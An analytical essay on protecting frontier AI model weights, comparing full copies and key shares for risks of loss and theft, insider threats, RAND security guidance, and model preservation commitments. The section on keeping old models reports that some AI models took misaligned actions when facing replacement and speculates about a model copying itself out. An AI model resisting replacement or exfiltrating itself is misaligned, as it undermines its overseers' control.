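Splitting the model into shares can reduce the risks of both loss and theft. Suppose any two of three sites together can rebuild the model and one alone reveals nothing. A disaster then has to destroy at least two shares, and a thief has to steal at least two. The probability of loss is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the probability of theft is the same with q in place of p. Both are about 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of the risk with a single copy.

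But a model can't run while it is split up, so the developer also needs readable weights on a cluster to train it or serve customers, and a thief can attack them there. With one working copy and two-of-three shares elsewhere, the chance of losing everything is about 0.0003% and the chance of theft is 1.03%, nearly all of it from the working copy.

The formula for theft also applies to people who can read the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, imagines a company with 50 such employees. Even if each has a 98% chance of not stealing the weights, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^50, or about 36%. He doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much trust.

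A new site also adds to the risk of insider theft because it needs guards, technicians and administrators. RAND's level 3 allows 20 people to copy weights. If each independently has a 2% chance of being a thief, the chance of at least one thief among them is about 33%. If every copy needs two people's approval, a theft takes two dishonest employees, and the chance of having at least two among the 20 is about 6%. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

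### One administrator, one key

The model so far assumes that sites fail independently. In practice, one event can reach several sites, for example if an intruder takes over an administrator account that can delete files at all of them. If an event that affects every site this way has probability c, the chance of losing every copy becomes c + (1 − c)p^n.

If c is 0.1%, the chance of loss with two copies is about 0.11% instead of 0.01%. A third copy lowers it only to 0.1001% and adds almost a percentage point to the risk of theft. More copies can't bring the chance of loss below c, so a developer in this position should separate the accounts before paying for another site.

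A shared weakness does even more damage to a system of shares. If one administrator can read all three shares, and an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over that account, the chance of theft rises from 0.03% to 1.03%. That is slightly higher than with one ordinary copy, even though the developer pays for three sites. The same problem arises if a single stored key can decrypt the pieces held at all three sites, provided the thief can also collect enough pieces. If the administrator can also delete the shares, the chance of loss returns to about 1%.

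With full copies, overlap between the sites makes loss more likely and theft less likely than the formula gives. A second copy on the same cluster adds almost no risk of theft, because an intruder who can already read the weights there gains nothing from finding another copy.

Using different products at each site makes a shared failure less likely, but according to the NIST commentary that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, the added complexity can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. The commentary also suggests rotating two-person approval duty among staff to make collusion less likely.

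### What a loss costs and what a theft costs

To choose between these arrangements, a developer has to compare the harm from a loss, L, with the harm from a theft, T. L includes retraining, if that is possible, and the delay. T includes a competitor's gain and any harm that people do with the stolen model.

Suppose each copy independently has probability p of being lost and q of being stolen, losing every copy does harm L, and the theft of any copy does harm T. A second copy reduces the expected harm from loss by p(1 − p)L and increases the expected harm from theft by q(1 − q)T. If p and q are equal, the second copy is worth having only if L is greater than T. A third copy reduces the expected harm from loss by a further p²(1 − p)L and adds q(1 − q)²T to the expected harm from theft. If p and q are both 1%, the third copy is worth having only if L is more than 99 times T.

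The table gives the expected yearly cost, assuming that losing the model would cost $1 billion. In one case, a theft does $0.3 billion of harm, mostly by helping a competitor. In the other, it does $10 billion of harm because somebody uses the model in a serious attack. All these amounts are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of running the sites.

| Arrangement | Chance of loss | Chance of theft | Expected cost if theft does $0.3 billion of harm | Expected cost if theft does $10 billion of harm |
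|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 1% | 1% | $13 million | $110 million |
| Two full copies | 0.01% | 1.99% | $6.1 million | $199 million |
| Three full copies | 0.0001% | 2.97% | $8.9 million | $297 million |
| One working copy plus two-of-three shares | 0.0003% | 1.03% | $3.1 million | $103 million |
| Two-of-three shares only | 0.03% | 0.03% | $0.4 million | $3.3 million |

For the less dangerous model, a second full copy halves the expected cost and a third raises it again. For the dangerous model, a second full copy nearly doubles the expected cost. For both models, backing up a working copy with shares is better than adding a full copy.

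For a dangerous model, the security of the working copy matters more than the form of the backup. Adding shares to a single working copy saves about $7 million a year, while halving the working copy's chance of theft would save about $50 million.

The developer pays most of the cost of a loss, but other people may suffer most of the harm from a theft. A developer that counted only its own costs might treat the theft of a dangerous model as doing $0.3 billion of harm, and so keep a second full copy when society would be better off without it. RAND argues more generally that one security team's idiosyncratic view can affect far more people than those at its own company, so outsiders need some way to assess it.

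### How many copies the guidance allows

RAND's 2024 report argues for keeping few copies. At level 2, it recommends gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this centralization. Researchers may otherwise leave untracked copies on their own servers. At level 3, the weights are stored in a small number of centrally managed locations, and managers decide in advance how many copies may exist.

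The security of the weakest copy can matter more than the number of copies, mainly because a thief can choose which one to attack. RAND warns that weights can be stolen from a less secure copy even if the rest of the system is well protected. In the probability model, nine copies that each have a 0.1% chance of theft give a combined chance of about 0.9%. Adding a tenth with a 5% chance raises the total to about 5.9%. Moving that copy to a more secure site would reduce the risk far more than deleting several of the others.

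RAND allows more than one copy, though. Level 3 allows separate copies for training, research and serving customers, and level 4 allows several protected setups that each hold one. At level 5, RAND expects a developer to need many specialised security modules to serve a model at scale. This approach leaves room for a backup site built to the same standard as the main one, but not for a readable copy in an ordinary warehouse.

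RAND's rule that security comes before availability at level 5 is mainly about how staff behave during an outage. For example, they are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix an urgent fault. The rule doesn't stop them from preparing a second protected copy beforehand. The level 5 policy on keys is harder to reconcile with backup, because RAND accepts that if a key is lost, the data are "lost forever".

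A separate RAND list of controls is more favourable to backups. It includes regular backups, isolated storage and a central inventory of models in use, but sets no number of copies. A developer can follow both RAND documents by adding a properly protected backup site to the inventory.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* also qualifies its advice on immutable backups, which applies only "depending on the requirements of the system". The guidance is for organisations that deploy AI systems, many of which run another company's model and can usually get a new copy from the supplier if they lose it. A frontier developer often has no such supplier, so it has more reason to make backups and, because its model is more valuable to thieves, more reason to limit their number.

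Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these differences in scope. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of weights, and the documents were also written with different attackers in mind. A ransomware gang mainly increases the chance of loss, which favours keeping another copy, while a foreign intelligence service mainly increases the chance of theft, which favours keeping fewer copies.

Adding full copies of a model helps protect against sabotage but makes theft easier. This conflict matters for a model that needs protection from the strongest states and whose loss would be very damaging. Thiergart and colleagues consider such a model, which might be doing most of a developer's AI research. Splitting the backup into shares reduces the conflict but may not satisfy RAND's strict policy on keys.

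### Promises to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This obligation extends far beyond the next few days or months, which most arguments about backup concern.

Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping copies of retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. More speculatively, models may have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. Anthropic also cited safety, because in tests some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. It hopes to reduce this risk by handling retirement in a way models find less concerning. If that works, keeping an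 official copy might give a model slightly less reason to try to send out a copy of itself.

Anthropic has since restated its commitment to preserve weights, in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, without extending it to every model it trains. It retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to others on request. It did not promise to keep every retired model available, because the cost of serving old models grows roughly in proportion to their number. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude also includes a pledge to keep the weights of deployed models for as long as the company exists.

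The 2025 commitment covers weights, so it doesn't require Anthropic to keep optimizer states or every checkpoint from a training run. It also excludes unfinished models and finished ones that the company neither releases nor uses significantly. Anthropic calls the step small and low-cost, which is plausible for storage. Twenty models with a trillion parameters each would take up 40 TB in 16-bit form, which fits on two LTO-10 tapes. Running the models again would also require the code that defines each one and the software that turns text into tokens, but these files are small.

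Protecting the archive for decades is harder. If a single copy has a 1% chance of loss each year, the chance of losing it within ten years is 9.6%. If staff keep two full copies, check them every year, and replace any that are lost, the ten-year chance of losing both is about 0.1%. But the chance of theft rises to 18%, because replacing a stolen copy doesn't undo the theft.

Key shares suit retired models well because nobody needs a working copy. With two-of-three shares and yearly checks, the chance of loss over ten years is about 0.3%. If the shares never change, the ten-year chance of theft is about 2.6%, because a thief could steal one share in the second year and another in the eighth. If the custodians issue new shares every year and destroy the old ones, a thief has to steal two from the same year, which reduces the chance to about 0.3%.

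A company may fail while its models are still useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed Anthropic's promise but noted that it makes the models' preservation depend on the company's survival. He suggested arranging for others to take over the weights if the company ends before they are safe to release. A successor would need a secure site, trained custodians, money for guards, and a legal right to the weights that holds up in bankruptcy, since creditors might want to sell them. If it took custody before the company failed, thieves would have another site to attack, unless it held only a share.

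Some critics object to taking models out of service at all, so keeping an encrypted copy in a vault would not satisfy them. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written for the research group Anima Labs but not reviewed by it, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being taken out of service and that the practice harms the alignment of future models. Keeping every old model in service would meet this objection, but each would then need a working copy that a thief could attack.

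Preserving checkpoints for decades is also hard to combine with RAND's level 5 policy on keys. Two protected devices, each with its own key, would allow both, but the cost rises as the archive grows.

The harm from a theft doesn't always shrink as a model ages. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that newer models make a stolen one less useful in competition between countries, but he worried more about misuse, which a better successor doesn't prevent. A developer could therefore relax protection for an old model if open models have caught up with it, but not merely because the old model has been retired.

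### When losing a checkpoint is the better outcome

For most checkpoints, theft would clearly do more harm than loss. A training run saves many checkpoints, and losing one does almost no harm as long as another saved shortly before or after it survives, but a thief could run the model from any late one. Staff should therefore delete most checkpoints once newer ones replace them.

Developers also make versions of a model for testing, such as one trained to answer dangerous questions instead of refusing. Such a version may take only days to recreate from the main model, so losing it matters little, but a thief could use it for harm straight away. Deleting it after the tests is sensible but removes only part of the danger because, as Nevo points out in the Rodriguez and Harris interview, a thief who has the ordinary version can remove its safeguards with further training.

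Destroying a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release removes the risk that someone will steal it, but also removes evidence. Researchers may need the model to learn how the dangerous ability arose or to test defences against it. If the model was misaligned, they may want to compare it with later ones. Keeping it only as shares, with no working copy, preserves these options at a much lower risk of theft than leaving it on a cluster. If even that risk is too high, staff can destroy the shares, because the developer could train a similar model later but could not undo a theft.

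A backup also affects whether staff should destroy a working copy during an attack. Suppose they see signs of an intruder and can stop a theft only by erasing the weights immediately. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm and erasing the weights without a backup would cost $1 billion, erasing is the better choice only if the chance that a theft is under way exceeds 10%. With a good backup that costs $20 million in lost time to restore, that threshold falls to 0.2%.

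A well-protected backup can therefore reduce the risk of theft as well as the risk of loss, because it lets staff erase the weights on weak evidence. The same applies to chips that erase their contents when they detect tampering, since a false alarm then causes a delay of a few days instead of the loss of the model. But an attacker might trigger false alarms on purpose to keep the model out of use. The backup also must not accept the same erase command, or an intruder who can send it could destroy every copy.
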